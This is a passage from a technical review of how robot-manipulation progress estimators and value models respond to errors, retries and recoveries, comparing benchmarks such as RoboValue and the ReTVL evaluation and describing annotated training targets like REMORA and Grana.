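The alternative works only as well as its target, which depends on how annotators mark errors. During an error, the target falls no faster than it had been rising. Suppose the first grasp is worth 0.4, as before, and annotators mark only the one second in which the cup falls as an error. The target then dips from 0.55 to 0.51 and is back above 0.55 about a second later, so a score that never falls would still correlate with it almost perfectly. If annotators mark the whole period until the regrasp, the target falls to 0.33 and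 the correlation for such a score is about 0.76.

Wang, Niu and colleagues' results on a bottle task also suggest that rank correlation is not very sensitive to errors. They trained both SARM and their own estimator, REMORA, on the same error-aware targets and tested them on 120 runs, 25 of which contained mistakes. SARM had the higher rank correlation (0.978 versus 0.959), although REMORA had a slightly smaller average error (0.033 versus 0.035). In the one run with an error that they plot for this task, REMORA also follows the fall and the recovery more closely. The correlation covers every frame, and errors take up only about 2% of the bottle recordings, so it mostly reflects how the estimators order ordinary progress.

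### Measuring the score around each retry

Qin and colleagues looked at the retries themselves. A human operator controlled a Piper robot arm in four tasks:

- putting a spoon on a plate
- stacking three blocks
- folding a towel twice
- opening a drawer, putting a cylinder inside and closing it

The estimators' test set for each task contained 20 held-out runs, a mix of clean successes, successes with retries and failures. Annotators marked when the operator started to correct an error. Three annotators differed by only 0.19 seconds on average about this moment, much less than about when the trouble began or when the recovery was complete.

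The evaluation gives each recorded frame a score $v(t)$, at 30 frames per second. Most of the local measures use windows of 30 frames, or one second, on either side of the marked moment $r$. Two of them depend on how far the score has dropped from its highest value in the last second,

$$D(t) = \max_{t-30 \,\le\, u \,\le\, t} v(u) - v(t).$$

The six measures are as follows.

- VOC, calculated on clean successes only.
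- Outcome accuracy is the share of runs that the final score sorts correctly into successes and failures, with a threshold of 0.9.
- Drop AUC shows whether large drops are concentrated around retries. Qin and colleagues take the largest $D(t)$ within one second of each retry and in comparison windows at least two seconds away from any retry. They then calculate the area under the precision-recall curve for telling the two kinds of window apart.
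- Drop probability is the share of retries with a conspicuous drop within one second. A drop is conspicuous if $D(t)$ exceeds both 0.01 and the 90th percentile for that run.
- Fall before the retry ("Pre > Retry" in the paper) is the share of retries for which the average score over the preceding second is higher than $v(r)$.
- Rise after the retry ("Post > Retry") is the share for which the average over the following second is higher than $v(r)$.

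The ReTVL paper compares its own estimator, ReTVL, with three existing approaches. TOPReward prompts a pretrained vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. Robometer is a general-purpose estimator trained partly on rewound runs. RECAP-Value is the paper's own implementation of the countdown method behind π*0.6. ReTVL is trained on annotated retries to give a lower score at the retry than before or after it. The last column of the table shows the result that a score rising at every frame would get.

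| Measure | TOPReward | Robometer | RECAP-Value | ReTVL | Always rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 0.903 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Outcome accuracy | 0.844 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Drop AUC | 0.264 | 0.237 | 0.372 | 0.797 | – |
| Drop probability | 0.612 | 0.435 | 0.721 | 0.874 | 0 |
| Fall before retry | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Rise after retry | 0.917 | 0.828 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 1.000 |

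The three existing approaches order clean runs well, and RECAP-Value's final score matched the outcome of every run. But in most retries, their scores when the correction began were no lower than their average over the preceding second. Robometer had the highest VOC, and its score fell in the fewest retries.

The figures for the rise after a retry are much higher, at 0.83 to 0.92. A score that always rises gets 1.00 on this measure without detecting any recovery, so a rise is only informative where the score also fell. The share of retries with a fall and the share with a rise together limit how often both could have happened. TOPReward's score fell and then rose at between 25% and 33% of the retries, RECAP-Value's at 15% to 30%, Robometer's at no more than 9% and ReTVL's at 71% to 74%.

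### Should the score have fallen at all?

The errors in this test were mainly missed grasps, misaligned grasps and inaccurate placements. An accurate score may stay flat through a missed grasp, but the measure that checks for a fall in the score before a retry would count this as a failure. Yu and colleagues' test of *WARP-RM* was more lenient, since a mistake only had to register as slower progress.

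Even so, flat scores alone don't easily explain the low figures. A flat score with small random fluctuations would be lower at the retry about half the time. The figures for all three existing approaches are well below that, so their scores evidently tended to rise in the second before the correction. Some of this rise could be legitimate, for example if the gripper was still getting closer to the spoon, but at least part of it is probably credit for an attempt that was failing.

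The test also requires the correction to start within about a second of the loss, or even a perfectly accurate score will fail it. If the robot with the cup doesn't turn back until 10 seconds, the one-second window runs from 9 to 10 seconds. The cup is already on the table by then, and an accurate score would have fallen by 0.6 before the window began. Human operators may often react that quickly to a bad grasp, and judging by ReTVL's 0.740, a fall is measurable at most of these retries. A policy that carries on for several seconds without its object would need a longer window.

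Drop probability partly avoids this, because it covers two seconds around the retry and each drop can reach back a further second. RECAP-Value scores much higher on this measure (0.721) than on the fall before the retry (0.296). But about a tenth of the frames in a run exceed the run's 90th percentile by definition, so some two-second windows will contain one by chance. RECAP-Value's Drop AUC of 0.372 suggests that many of its larger drops occurred elsewhere. How far that AUC is above chance is difficult to say, because a random ordering's score would equal the proportion of windows that contain retries, which Qin and colleagues do not report.

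Some of the drops in score may also come just after the correction starts. When an operator opens the gripper and backs away from a badly held spoon, the scene looks more like an earlier stage of the task. If the score falls only then, a learner will penalise the operator's correction instead of the bad grasp. The published averages do not show how common this is.

Noise could explain part of TOPReward's result. *ViVa* (2026), which introduces an estimator built on a video-generation model, describes TOPReward's scores as noisy and flat on tasks such as shirt folding. A noisy score goes down more often than a smoothly rising one, so it passes the test for a fall more often. TOPReward has more falls than Robometer, a lower VOC and a similarly low Drop AUC, which is roughly what noise would produce.

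### How far the comparison extends

TOPReward was not trained on the four tasks, and Qin and colleagues do not make clear whether Robometer was. RECAP-Value started from Robometer's pretrained model and was then trained on recordings of each task, apparently the same 30 runs per task that ReTVL was trained on. None of these three existing approaches learned from the retry annotations.

RECAP-Value is the most useful comparison because it shares ReTVL's pretrained model and its input, eight images from one fixed camera that span 1.4 seconds. ReTVL's score fell at 74% of the retries, so the images must contain enough information to reveal most of them. RECAP-Value's score fell at 29.6%, and the difference most likely comes from the training targets.

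But this setting is hard for a countdown. Of the 120 training runs, 80 contained retries, 22 were clean successes and 18 were failures. If RECAP-Value trained on all of them, the clean runs could do little to offset the misleading labels around mistakes. Its score might fall more reliably if most of its runs were clean, as in the nine-to-one example with the cup.

ReTVL also has a considerable advantage on these measures because its training rewards a local minimum at the marked moment, which is what the fall and rise measures test for. The table is therefore stronger evidence about the weaknesses of the existing approaches than about how well ReTVL would do under a different definition of a correct score.

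Qin and colleagues do not state how many retries the test runs contained. If retries were as common as in training, where 80 runs contained 104 marked retries, the test runs contained about 70 across the four tasks. The gap between TOPReward and RECAP-Value on the fall before a retry would then be two or three retries, too few to rank them. The gap between either of them and ReTVL would be about 30 retries.

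All of these retries came from a human operator using one type of arm. Qin and colleagues also left out collisions, long detours, corrections that did not help and objects that fell out of reach. A policy's retries may look quite different. For instance, a policy might repeat the same bad grasp several times, while a person would usually adjust the approach.

### Estimators whose scores do fall

Some existing estimators do respond to errors, at least in published examples. The clearest case comes from Tan and colleagues, whose estimator compares a "before" and an "after" set of images, using pictures of the start and the goal as references. It predicts a relative change $H$. With $p$ for progress before and $q$ for progress after, the training target is

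$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q-p}{1-p} & \text{for an advance,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{q-p}{p} & \text{for a setback.} \end{cases}$$

An advance is scored as a share of the remaining distance, and a setback as a share of the distance already covered. For the cup, the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a change of −0.75, and the return to 0.4 at the regrasp is a change of +0.25. The final score averages three estimates. One accumulates these changes over the run, another compares the current images with the start, and the third compares them with the goal. The last two do not depend on how long the robot has taken, which should make it easier for the score to fall.

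In their demonstration, a person moves the board just as a robot is about to fit a block onto it. The robot ends up misaligned with the board, and the score drops sharply. The policy then lifts the block, moves it above the board, aligns it and inserts it, and the score peaks. The policy had learned the task by reinforcement learning with occasional human corrections, and it succeeded in more than 95% of its attempts.

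This rollout is good evidence that the score can fall and rebound during a real recovery. The rebound also suggests that the estimator was not just reacting to a board in an unfamiliar place, because the board was still in that place when the score peaked. But Tan and colleagues chose this single rollout to illustrate robustness, and they don't report how often the score falls after such errors. They also plot a rollout with incorrect insertions and misalignments, where their score stays closer to a human reference than VLAC's does.

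*To Err is Robotic* (2024) is an older example in which the policy makes real mistakes and the system starts the retries by itself. The robot abandons an attempt and tries again when a learned value function, which estimates how promising the current situation is, indicates that things have got worse. In one plotted run, a plastic lime slips out of the gripper three times. Each time, the change in value drops below the threshold within a few frames and triggers a retry. In some other runs, the robot gives up on a bad grasp before trying to lift the object. The value function is evidently good enough to use as a monitor, but the plot alone doesn't show how it scored the second grasp.

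*ViVa* likewise shows value dropping at execution errors and rising at milestones. It cautions that a higher overall correlation does not necessarily mean a better value function, even though its own correlations are high.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines successful runs in which a person intervened. Its progress model picks out hesitation during an insertion, a wrong grasp, and movement in the wrong direction during pick-and-place. The model learns without human labels of bad segments, so the paper checks the segments it selects against the robot's motion. In these segments, the robot took less direct paths and deviated more from the expected direction than in normal ones. This is evidence that the model detects inefficient motion, but weaker evidence that it separates mistakes from repairs, because turning back to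 regrasp an object is also a detour.

These examples are compatible with the low figures in Qin and colleagues' test. A lime falling from a gripper or a board that has suddenly moved changes the image much more than a spoon held slightly crooked. Researchers also tend to plot runs in which their method works. Running Tan and colleagues' estimator on the retries from the Piper arm would show how much of the difference comes from the estimator and how much from the size of the error.

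### Retries and hesitations in Suboptimal-Value-Bench

A larger set of imperfect runs exists in Suboptimal-Value-Bench, the benchmark of 800 trajectories that Wang, Li and colleagues assembled to test their World Value Model. They report state-of-the-art performance on it. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists these figures for Wang, Li and colleagues' model:

| Part of the benchmark | VOC on retry segments | Error during hesitations |
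|---|---|---|
| AgileX robots | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| ARX robots | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| RoboSuite simulator | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The same listing gives the model a VOC of 0.92 to 0.99 on expert demonstrations, so agreement is clearly lower on retries. The listing does not specify the reference order, which affects how to interpret this result. From just before the drop to the regrasp, an accurate score for the cup, sampled once a second, would have a correlation of only 0.25 with time but 1.00 with true progress. A value of 0.79 would therefore be a bad sign if the reference is time, and a fairly good one if it is the human frame annotations. The annotations seem more likely, since Wang, Li and colleagues collected them for this benchmark.

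The error during hesitations is a root mean squared error. A hesitation is a stall, so the correct score is flat. On short pauses, a score that simply rises with elapsed time could also achieve errors of 0.04 to 0.07. If a robot hesitates for 2 seconds in a 20-second run and the score keeps rising at its average pace, it drifts by 0.10 and the root mean squared error is about 0.06. The reported errors would be much more impressive if the hesitations took up a large part of the run. The listing doesn't give the length of the hesitations, the scores of other estimators, or whether people or policies produced the retries.

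## Whether estimators tell a successful recovery from a failed one

A robot that goes back for a dropped cup may fail to pick it up. Qin and colleagues left failed corrections out of their test, so they would not have noticed if an estimator's score rose whenever the robot turned back. *RoboValue*, the benchmark with simulated and real robots mentioned earlier, compares failed corrections with successful ones.

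### Three endings to the same mistake

The benchmark covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 on real hardware, with 2,792 test recordings. Human operators produced all of them with handheld virtual-reality controllers, including the mistakes. For each staged mistake they recorded three versions, matching the starting scene and the error as closely as they could:

- In an error continuation, the robot carries on with the task without correcting the error.
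- In an effective recovery, it corrects the error and then finishes the task.
- In an ineffective recovery, it tries to correct the error, fails, and carries on anyway.

In one scenario, a blue pen slips out of the gripper on its way to a pen holder. In the first version, the robot performs the insertion with an empty gripper, a behaviour Peng and colleagues reported in policies. In the second, it retrieves the pen and inserts it. In the third, it tries to pick the pen up, fails, and again performs the insertion with an empty gripper. In all three versions, the robot then moves on to the remaining pens. Other scenarios involve misplacements, such as a teapot left partly off its mat.

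Annotators marked the start and end of the initial error and the end of the subtask in which it happened. For both kinds of recovery, they also marked the moment when the outcome becomes visible. A firm grip on the cup and a near miss can look the same while the fingers are closing, but once the arm lifts, the cup either comes with it or stays on the table. An estimator can be expected to distinguish the two versions only after that moment.

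### Measuring when the error began

Failure-point localization (FPL) measures how far the largest fall in the score is from the start of the error. The calculation ignores reversals smaller than a fifth of the run's largest drop, finds the largest remaining decline, and takes the peak before it as the estimated start $\hat t$. For a run of length $T$ with an error that really began at $t^*$,

$$\text{FPL} = \frac{1}{T}\begin{cases} |\hat t - t^*| & \text{if the score declines,} \\ \max(t^*,\, T - t^*) & \text{if it never does.} \end{cases}$$

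The robot drops the cup 8 seconds into a 20-second run. If the score stays high while the empty gripper hovers near the shelf, then starts to fall at 10 seconds, the FPL is 2/20 = 0.10. If the score's largest fall comes at 3 seconds, perhaps because the arm hides the cup from the camera, the FPL is 5/20 = 0.25, even if the score also dips when the cup drops. If the score never falls, the FPL is 12/20 = 0.60.

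*RoboValue* multiplies these values by 100. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. Random estimates score about 32, because two random moments in a run are on average a third of its length apart.

### Measuring the response to each stage

Trajectory recovery reasoning (TRR) is the measure that deals with recoveries directly. It checks whether the score moves in the right direction during each annotated stage $s$. *RoboValue* compares every earlier score in the stage with every later one and weights each difference by the durations that the two scores represent. If $R_s$ is the sum of the weighted rises and $F_s$ the sum of the weighted falls, both counted as positive numbers, the direction is

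$$D_s = \frac{R_s - F_s}{R_s + F_s}.$$

It is 1 if the score only rises, −1 if it only falls, and 0 if it is constant.

The score must fall during the initial error ($D_f < 0$) in all three versions. After that, the requirements are as follows:

- If the robot carries on, the score must not rise overall ($D_c \le 0$).
- In an effective recovery, it must rise during the attempt and keep rising once the outcome is visible ($D_r > 0$ and $D_o > 0$).
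- In an ineffective recovery, it must rise during the attempt and fall once the outcome is visible ($D_r > 0$ and $D_o < 0$).

A run passes only if every stage is correct, and TRR is the share of runs that pass. The following invented scores are for a robot that drops the cup, reaches for it and misses. The samples are evenly spaced, so the weights cancel out.

| Stage | Scores | $D_s$ | Required | Result |
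|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial error | 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 | −1.00 | Below 0 | Correct |
| Attempt | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | +1.00 | Above 0 | Correct |
| Outcome visible | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 | +0.50 | Below 0 | Wrong |

In the last stage, the rises between earlier and later scores add up to 0.60 and the falls to 0.20, so the direction is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.50. The score falls at first but then rebounds even though the cup is still on the table, so the whole run fails.

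An estimator that guessed each direction at random would pass a quarter of the error continuations and an eighth of each kind of recovery, for an average of 16.7%. Random scores in *RoboValue* reached 16.8%, while an estimator whose score always rises gets 0%.

TRR's requirement that the score rise during a recovery attempt is debatable. Under the definitions used so far, reaching for a dropped cup doesn't restore any progress until the gripper holds the cup again. A score that stays at 0.20 until then would be accurate and would never reward a fruitless attempt, but it would fail TRR on both kinds of recovery. TRR also ignores the size of each change, so a fall of 0.01 counts as much as a fall of 0.60.

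### Results in simulation and on real robots

*RoboValue* tests 17 models "zero-shot", without any example of the task, and seven "one-shot", with one demonstration per task. Besides estimators discussed earlier, they include:

- RoboFAC, which answers questions about robot failures
- Flora, which grades how much of a task a recording completes
- RynnValue, which predicts the time remaining
- ProcVLM, which divides progress into subtasks
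- LIV, which measures how well a single image matches the instruction
- general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol

The table shows the main results as percentages. The published averages weight simulation and real robots equally, so each real-robot value here is calculated by doubling the published average and then subtracting the average over the simulated tasks.

| Model | TRR, simulated | TRR, real | FPL, simulated | FPL, real |
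|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot** | | | | |
| RoboFAC-7B | 33 | 35 | 39 | 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 33 | 28 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 30 | 35 | 34 |
| Flora | 28 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Robometer-4B | 22 | 28 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 23 | 34 | 38 |
| RynnValue-4B | 25 | 21 | 40 | 43 |
| TOPReward-32B | 14 | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| **One-shot** | | | | |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview, 8B | 38 | 40 | 29 | 27 |
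| Robo-Dopamine, 8B | 32 | 41 | 32 | 31 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 26 | 16 | 31 | 34 |
| VLAC-8B | 15 | 16 | 30 | 28 |

Even the best model fails on about three runs in five. The models aren't generally worse on real robots than in simulation, so unrealistic simulated images are probably not the main problem.

Most models are also poor at locating errors. Only five of the 17 zero-shot models have a lower average FPL than random scores. Flora has the lowest, at 25, which would still be an error of five seconds in a 20-second run. A model can respond to an error and still mislocate it if its score falls further elsewhere. In one published example, RoboFAC's score falls near the start of the error but falls further during normal work earlier in the run, which gives an FPL of 45. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview gets 2.5 on the same run.

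Results also vary between tasks. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview passes 89% of the runs in which the robot puts tubes into a rack and 4% of those in which it arranges number tiles. GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora and Claude Opus 5.5 pass none of the number-tile runs. The increments in the simulated results imply only 18 to 45 runs per task, so one run can change a task's result by up to six points. RoboFAC's small lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore very weak evidence that it is better.

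### Which scores rebound after a failed correction

The results for individual stages show whether an estimator distinguishes a correction that worked from one that didn't. The total doesn't show this, because a run can fail TRR at any stage. A score that didn't depend on the outcome would rise equally often in both cases, so the share of rises after effective corrections and the share of falls after ineffective ones would add up to at most 100%. The last column shows how far each model's sum exceeds 100%, which would be 100 points for a perfect estimator.

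| Model | Falls at initial error | Rises after correction worked | Falls after correction failed | Points above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.0 | 89.1 | 48.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.6 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview, 8B | 70.8 | 85.1 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Flora | 58.4 | 89.3 | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 45.6 | 26.6 |
| RynnValue-4B | 46.0 | 85.0 | 41.4 | 26.4 |
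| Robometer-4B | 52.7 | 79.9 | 44.5 | 24.4 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 69.7 | 53.3 | 64.6 | 17.9 |
| TOPReward-32B | 37.2 | 79.4 | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| LIV | 57.3 | 37.0 | 66.6 | 3.6 |

Most models respond to the outcome of a correction, but they score successes correctly far more often than failures. The scores of TOPReward-32B and of VLAC-8B with a demonstration each fall after only 28% of failed corrections, and those of Flora and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview fall after fewer than half. In one published run, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview's score drops when the correction fails but soon climbs back, much as in the invented example above.

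RoboFAC and LIV have the opposite problem: they often miss corrections that worked. RoboFAC has the highest zero-shot TRR partly because its score goes down a lot, and a drop is correct in two of the three versions. GPT-6.1 Sol does considerably better on the margin in the last column. That margin may slightly overstate how well all the models recognize effective corrections, because the robot can go on to complete the subtask after one, which can also raise the score.

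The error continuations, in which the robot carried on without correcting its mistake, are perhaps the most worrying. The score rose in 61% of these runs for Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview, 65% for TOPReward-32B and 55% for GPT-6.1 Sol. This fits the earlier suspicion that estimators base their scores partly on the arm's usual motions, although the results don't establish the cause.

The final scores are much more reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a successful run a higher final score than an unsuccessful run of the same task in 90% of comparisons, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview in 86%. The final score therefore often reflects a remaining problem even when the score moved in the wrong direction at the time. This makes final scores good enough for sorting recordings into successes and failures, but much less useful for deciding which actions deserve credit.

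### Forward progress as a guide to recovery

The gap that *RoboValue* found between tracking forward progress and detecting regressions also appears in its tables for recoveries. TOPReward-32B has a VOC of 0.94 on successful runs, but its TRR of 16% is slightly below that of random scores. RoboFAC has a VOC of only 0.20 but a higher TRR, 34%. Across the 17 zero-shot models, the rank correlation between VOC and TRR is about 0.2.

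*RoboValue* allows a cleaner comparison with ProcVLM, which it tests both with and without fine-tuning on one demonstration of the task. Fine-tuning raised the model's VOC from 0.51 to 0.91 but left its TRR at about 21%, so learning what a smooth run looks like evidently did not improve its response to recoveries.

*RoboValue* also plays successful runs forwards and then backwards in one continuous clip. Cycle-VOC is the average of two correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second, so a score that always rises gets 0. Cycle-VOC has a rank correlation of about 0.55 with TRR, which makes it a better guide to TRR than VOC is, but a model can do well on it and still miss many real errors. Robometer, which trains on rewound videos, has a Cycle-VOC of 0.89, yet its score falls at only 53% of real errors, barely above chance. Claude Opus 5.5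 has a Cycle-VOC of 0.81, and its score falls at 51% of real errors.

This is the most direct evidence so far that reversed playback is a poor substitute for real mistakes, but it isn't quite conclusive because some staged errors don't clearly reduce progress. For example, a teapot that has moved from the back of the table to the edge of its mat is arguably closer to its goal, yet an estimator that raises its score for this would fail TRR.

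### When the same scene means different progress

In some tasks, the scene looks almost the same at different stages of progress. When a robot has to strike a drum five times, for example, the scene after the second strike looks much like the scene after the fourth. *RoboValue* calculates ordinary VOC on successful runs of such tasks and calls the result Memory-VOC. To do well, a model needs to keep track of the earlier strikes, unless its score simply rises with time.

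| Model | Memory-VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Flora | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview, 8B | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| RynnValue-4B | −0.24 | 0.82 |

TOPReward-32B does so badly on reversed playback that its high Memory-VOC probably comes from a tendency for its scores to rise. Only Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol do well on both tests. Robometer and RynnValue each receive eight frames spread over the run so far, so access to earlier images is not enough to do well on both.

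Remembering completed work doesn't seem to be enough for judging recoveries. Flora passes both memory tests but only 26% of the ineffective-recovery tests, while Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview does poorly on the memory tests but passes 38% of the ineffective-recovery tests. Recognising a failed regrasp may mostly require a close look at the gripper, whereas counting drum strikes requires a record of the past.

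### A different robot or a different scene

*RoboValue* also changes the robot, or the lighting, surfaces and clutter around it. It reports FPL but not TRR for these changes. In the pen-holder task, for instance, the operators recorded recoveries only with the standard robot and scene. It is therefore unknown whether an estimator can still tell effective recoveries from ineffective ones on an unfamiliar robot.

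| Model | FPL, standard | FPL, different robot | FPL, different scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 25.5 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7 | 27.8 | 32.2 |
| Robometer-4B | 29.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview, 8B | 28.4 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| Random scores | 32.2 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

Flora is the most stable of these models. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview rises above the random level in the new scenes, perhaps because it compares the current images with a demonstration recorded in the standard scene. Robometer's performance drops more with a new robot. Changing the robot also weakens memory, lowering GPT-6.1 Sol's Memory-VOC from 0.90 to 0.78.

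### Size, inputs and training

Larger models are not consistently better at judging recoveries. TRR rises with size for RynnValue and both generations of Robo-Dopamine, but falls for TOPReward, VLAC and RoboReward. Doubling VLAC's demonstrations or cameras might matter more than quadrupling its parameters, but *RoboValue* doesn't vary these factors separately.

The Robo-Dopamine models, which have the four highest one-shot results, receive images from the front and both wrists. The wrist images may well help with regrasps, because they can show whether anything is between the fingers. VLAC also compares pairs of images and receives a demonstration, but its images come only from the front, and its TRR is 16% to 21%. This is consistent with the wrist images helping, although the two families also differ in their training data.

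*RoboValue* attributes the relatively good results of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview to training on failures and recoveries. But the original 8B model already averaged a TRR of 36.6%, and the newer one 38.8%, so the new training can't account for most of the result. The tested weights are also an early release that differs from the full 2.0 method. Training on questions about failures may explain RoboFAC's frequent falls, and training on failed and suboptimal actions may explain why Flora locates errors best.

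Robometer-4B and RoboReward-4B start from the same pretrained model, but Robometer learns frame-by-frame progress and comparisons between runs, while RoboReward learns five grades for whole clips. Robometer's TRR is 25% and RoboReward's is 3%. Part of the gap is due to RoboReward's coarse grades. If its grade stays the same throughout a stage, the direction is 0, which fails every requirement except the one for carrying on.

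### How much depends on the conversion of scores

The models produce very different outputs, which *RoboValue* converts into a score for every moment. RoboFAC normally writes text, so *RoboValue* has it choose among five levels of progress and averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are prompted to lower their estimate if completed work is undone. Most of the specialised estimators get no such instruction, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

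For models that predict changes, the method of adding them up also matters. In Robo-Dopamine's terms, the cup's fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a change of −0.75, as described earlier. VLAC's released rule applies every change, including a setback, to the remaining distance, so the same number would lower the score only to

$$0.8 + (1 - 0.8) \times (-0.75) = 0.65.$$

Although −0.75 may not mean the same thing in both models, VLAC's rule shrinks any setback near the end of a task. This wouldn't change the sign of a single drop, but it could make a late drop smaller than a minor earlier dip, which would distort the FPL.

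Sampling rate and number of samples had little effect on the rankings. When *RoboValue* varied them for four models, 46 of 48 pairwise rankings by TRR stayed the same. In one of the two exceptions, Robometer tied with Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview in simulation, even though their results on all runs of the same five tasks differ by about 15 points. The check used only a subset of the runs, so some gaps between models may depend heavily on which runs are included.

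### What other recordings could add

Staged mistakes make close comparisons possible, but they may be easier or harder to score than a policy's own mistakes. An operator who fails on purpose may move differently from a policy attempting the task. Each of these runs also contains only one planned error, while a policy might make five bad grasps in a row.

Existing datasets do not show whether estimators can tell a successful recovery from a failed one. Every episode in the ReSTEP dataset from Wang and colleagues ends in success, so there are no failed recoveries for comparison. *FailBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can judge whether whole runs succeeded. It includes 50 pairs of successful and failed policy runs from RoboArena, matched by scene, as well as recordings of human-operated assembly. Those pairs could show whether a model recognises the final result, but a label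 for the whole run doesn't identify when a correction worked or failed.

*RoboValue* doesn't train policies on the scores either. A rebound in the score after a failed regrasp could teach a policy to make useless attempts, but the harm would depend on the size of the rebound, which TRR doesn't measure, and on how the training method turns scores into rewards.

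## Progress targets built from annotated failures and recoveries

Developers can also train an estimator on recordings in which people have marked the errors. Because it is hard to judge how much progress an error undoes, developers use a formula to convert the marks into a progress target for every frame. The formulas discussed here all lower the target when the robot loses progress and raise it as the robot recovers, but by widely different amounts.

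### A fall that lasts as long as the error

The training targets for REMORA, the estimator that Wang, Niu and colleagues trained on their ReSTEP recordings, start from the same kind of subtask labels as SARM's, which rise evenly within each subtask. During an interval that annotators marked as an error, the target falls instead. If it stands at $v$ just before the error, has been rising by $\alpha$ per frame, and the error lasts $L$ frames, then the fall per frame is

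$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right).$$

The target therefore never falls faster than it had been rising, and it can't drop below zero. If the error ends at frame $c$ and the subtask ends at frame $d$ with the value $B$, the target then rises at a new rate:

$$\alpha^{+} = \frac{B - (v - \beta L)}{d - c}.$$

Suppose $v$ is 0.35, $\alpha$ is 0.002, and the error lasts 30 frames, or one second. $v/L$ is about 0.012, which is larger than $\alpha$, so $\beta$ is 0.002 and the target falls by 0.06 to 0.29. If the subtask ends at 0.5 and 105 frames remain, the new rate is 0.21/105 = 0.002, the same as the old rate. If 70 frames remain, the new rate is 0.003, so the target rises more per frame during a quick repair than during a slow one.

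How far the target falls depends on how long the error lasts, regardless of how much progress the robot lost. At the same rate, an error of half a second lowers the target by 0.03 and an error of three seconds lowers it by 0.18. The formula also lowers the target during an empty grasp, even though that only stalls progress.

The length of an error determines how far the progress target falls, so small differences in annotation change the target. REMORA's targets require annotators to mark when the trouble starts, and Qin and colleagues' annotators agreed less on this than on when the correction starts. In the example above, marking the error as ten frames longer increases the fall by 0.02, or a third.

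The formula also lets an error remove progress credited to finished subtasks, because the target can fall to zero instead of stopping at its value at the start of the current subtask. If a robot works on a subtask for two seconds and then spends three seconds in an error, the target falls below that starting value. This is probably uncommon in ReSTEP, where the average marked error lasts 0.9 seconds for parcels and 1.8 seconds for bottles.

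### Resetting only the current subtask

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use a rule that keeps the credit for finished subtasks. Their estimator, also called Grana, is a vision-language model that receives an ordered list of $K$ subtasks. It chooses the unfinished one and predicts local progress $p$ within it, from 0 to 1. With $k$ subtasks already complete, progress on the whole task is

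$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}.$$

Every subtask has the same share, whereas REMORA's shares depend on duration. The training targets use the same formula, with $k$ and $p$ taken from annotations. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and whether it succeeded. They also mark two kinds of interval:

- Suboptimal execution is clumsy but loses nothing, as when a screw is misaligned but still in the gripper.
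- Regressed execution involves a physical failure that undoes local progress, such as dropping the screw.

Everything else counts as nominal. The rest is calculation:

1. Split each subtask into attempts. A regressed interval ends one attempt, and the next attempt begins after that interval.
2. Decide how far the target climbs in each attempt. In an attempt that completes the subtask, it climbs to 1. In an attempt that ends in a regression after $T$ seconds, it climbs to $p_{\text{cap}} \min(1, T/T_{\min})$, where $p_{\text{cap}}$ is a ceiling below 1 and $T_{\min}$ is the shortest time in which a robot has reached that ceiling.
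3. Spread the climb over the attempt, with each nominal second counting 20 times as much as a suboptimal second.
4. Hold local progress at zero throughout regressed intervals.

A robot might take ten seconds to insert a plug and spend five of them pushing it against the rim of the socket. If annotators mark those five seconds as suboptimal, they account for 5/105 of the subtask's progress, or about 5%, and the five nominal seconds account for the other 95%. The target therefore stays almost flat while the robot is stuck, as it should.

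A dropped object is different. In Cao and colleagues' main example, a robot assembling a model airplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw when the screw slips. The slip occurs at frame 250 of a recording with 30 frames per second.

| Time within the subtask | What happens | Local target | Whole-task target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8.3 s | The robot works on inserting the screw | Rises to 0.88 | Rises from 6/9 to 6.88/9 |
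| 8.3–27.3 s | It loses the screw, brings a drill to the empty hole, returns the drill and reaches for the screw | 0 | 6/9 |
| 27.3–37.2 s | It regrasps the screw and inserts it | Rises from 0 to 1 | Rises from 6/9 to 7/9 |

The value of 0.88 comes from the second step. Cao and colleagues compared successful insertions with deliberately induced failures in more than 20 trials. The latest failures occurred just before the 95% point of the subtask, which the fastest run reached in about nine seconds. The first attempt lasted 8.33 seconds, so its target rises to 0.95 × 8.33/9 = 0.88.

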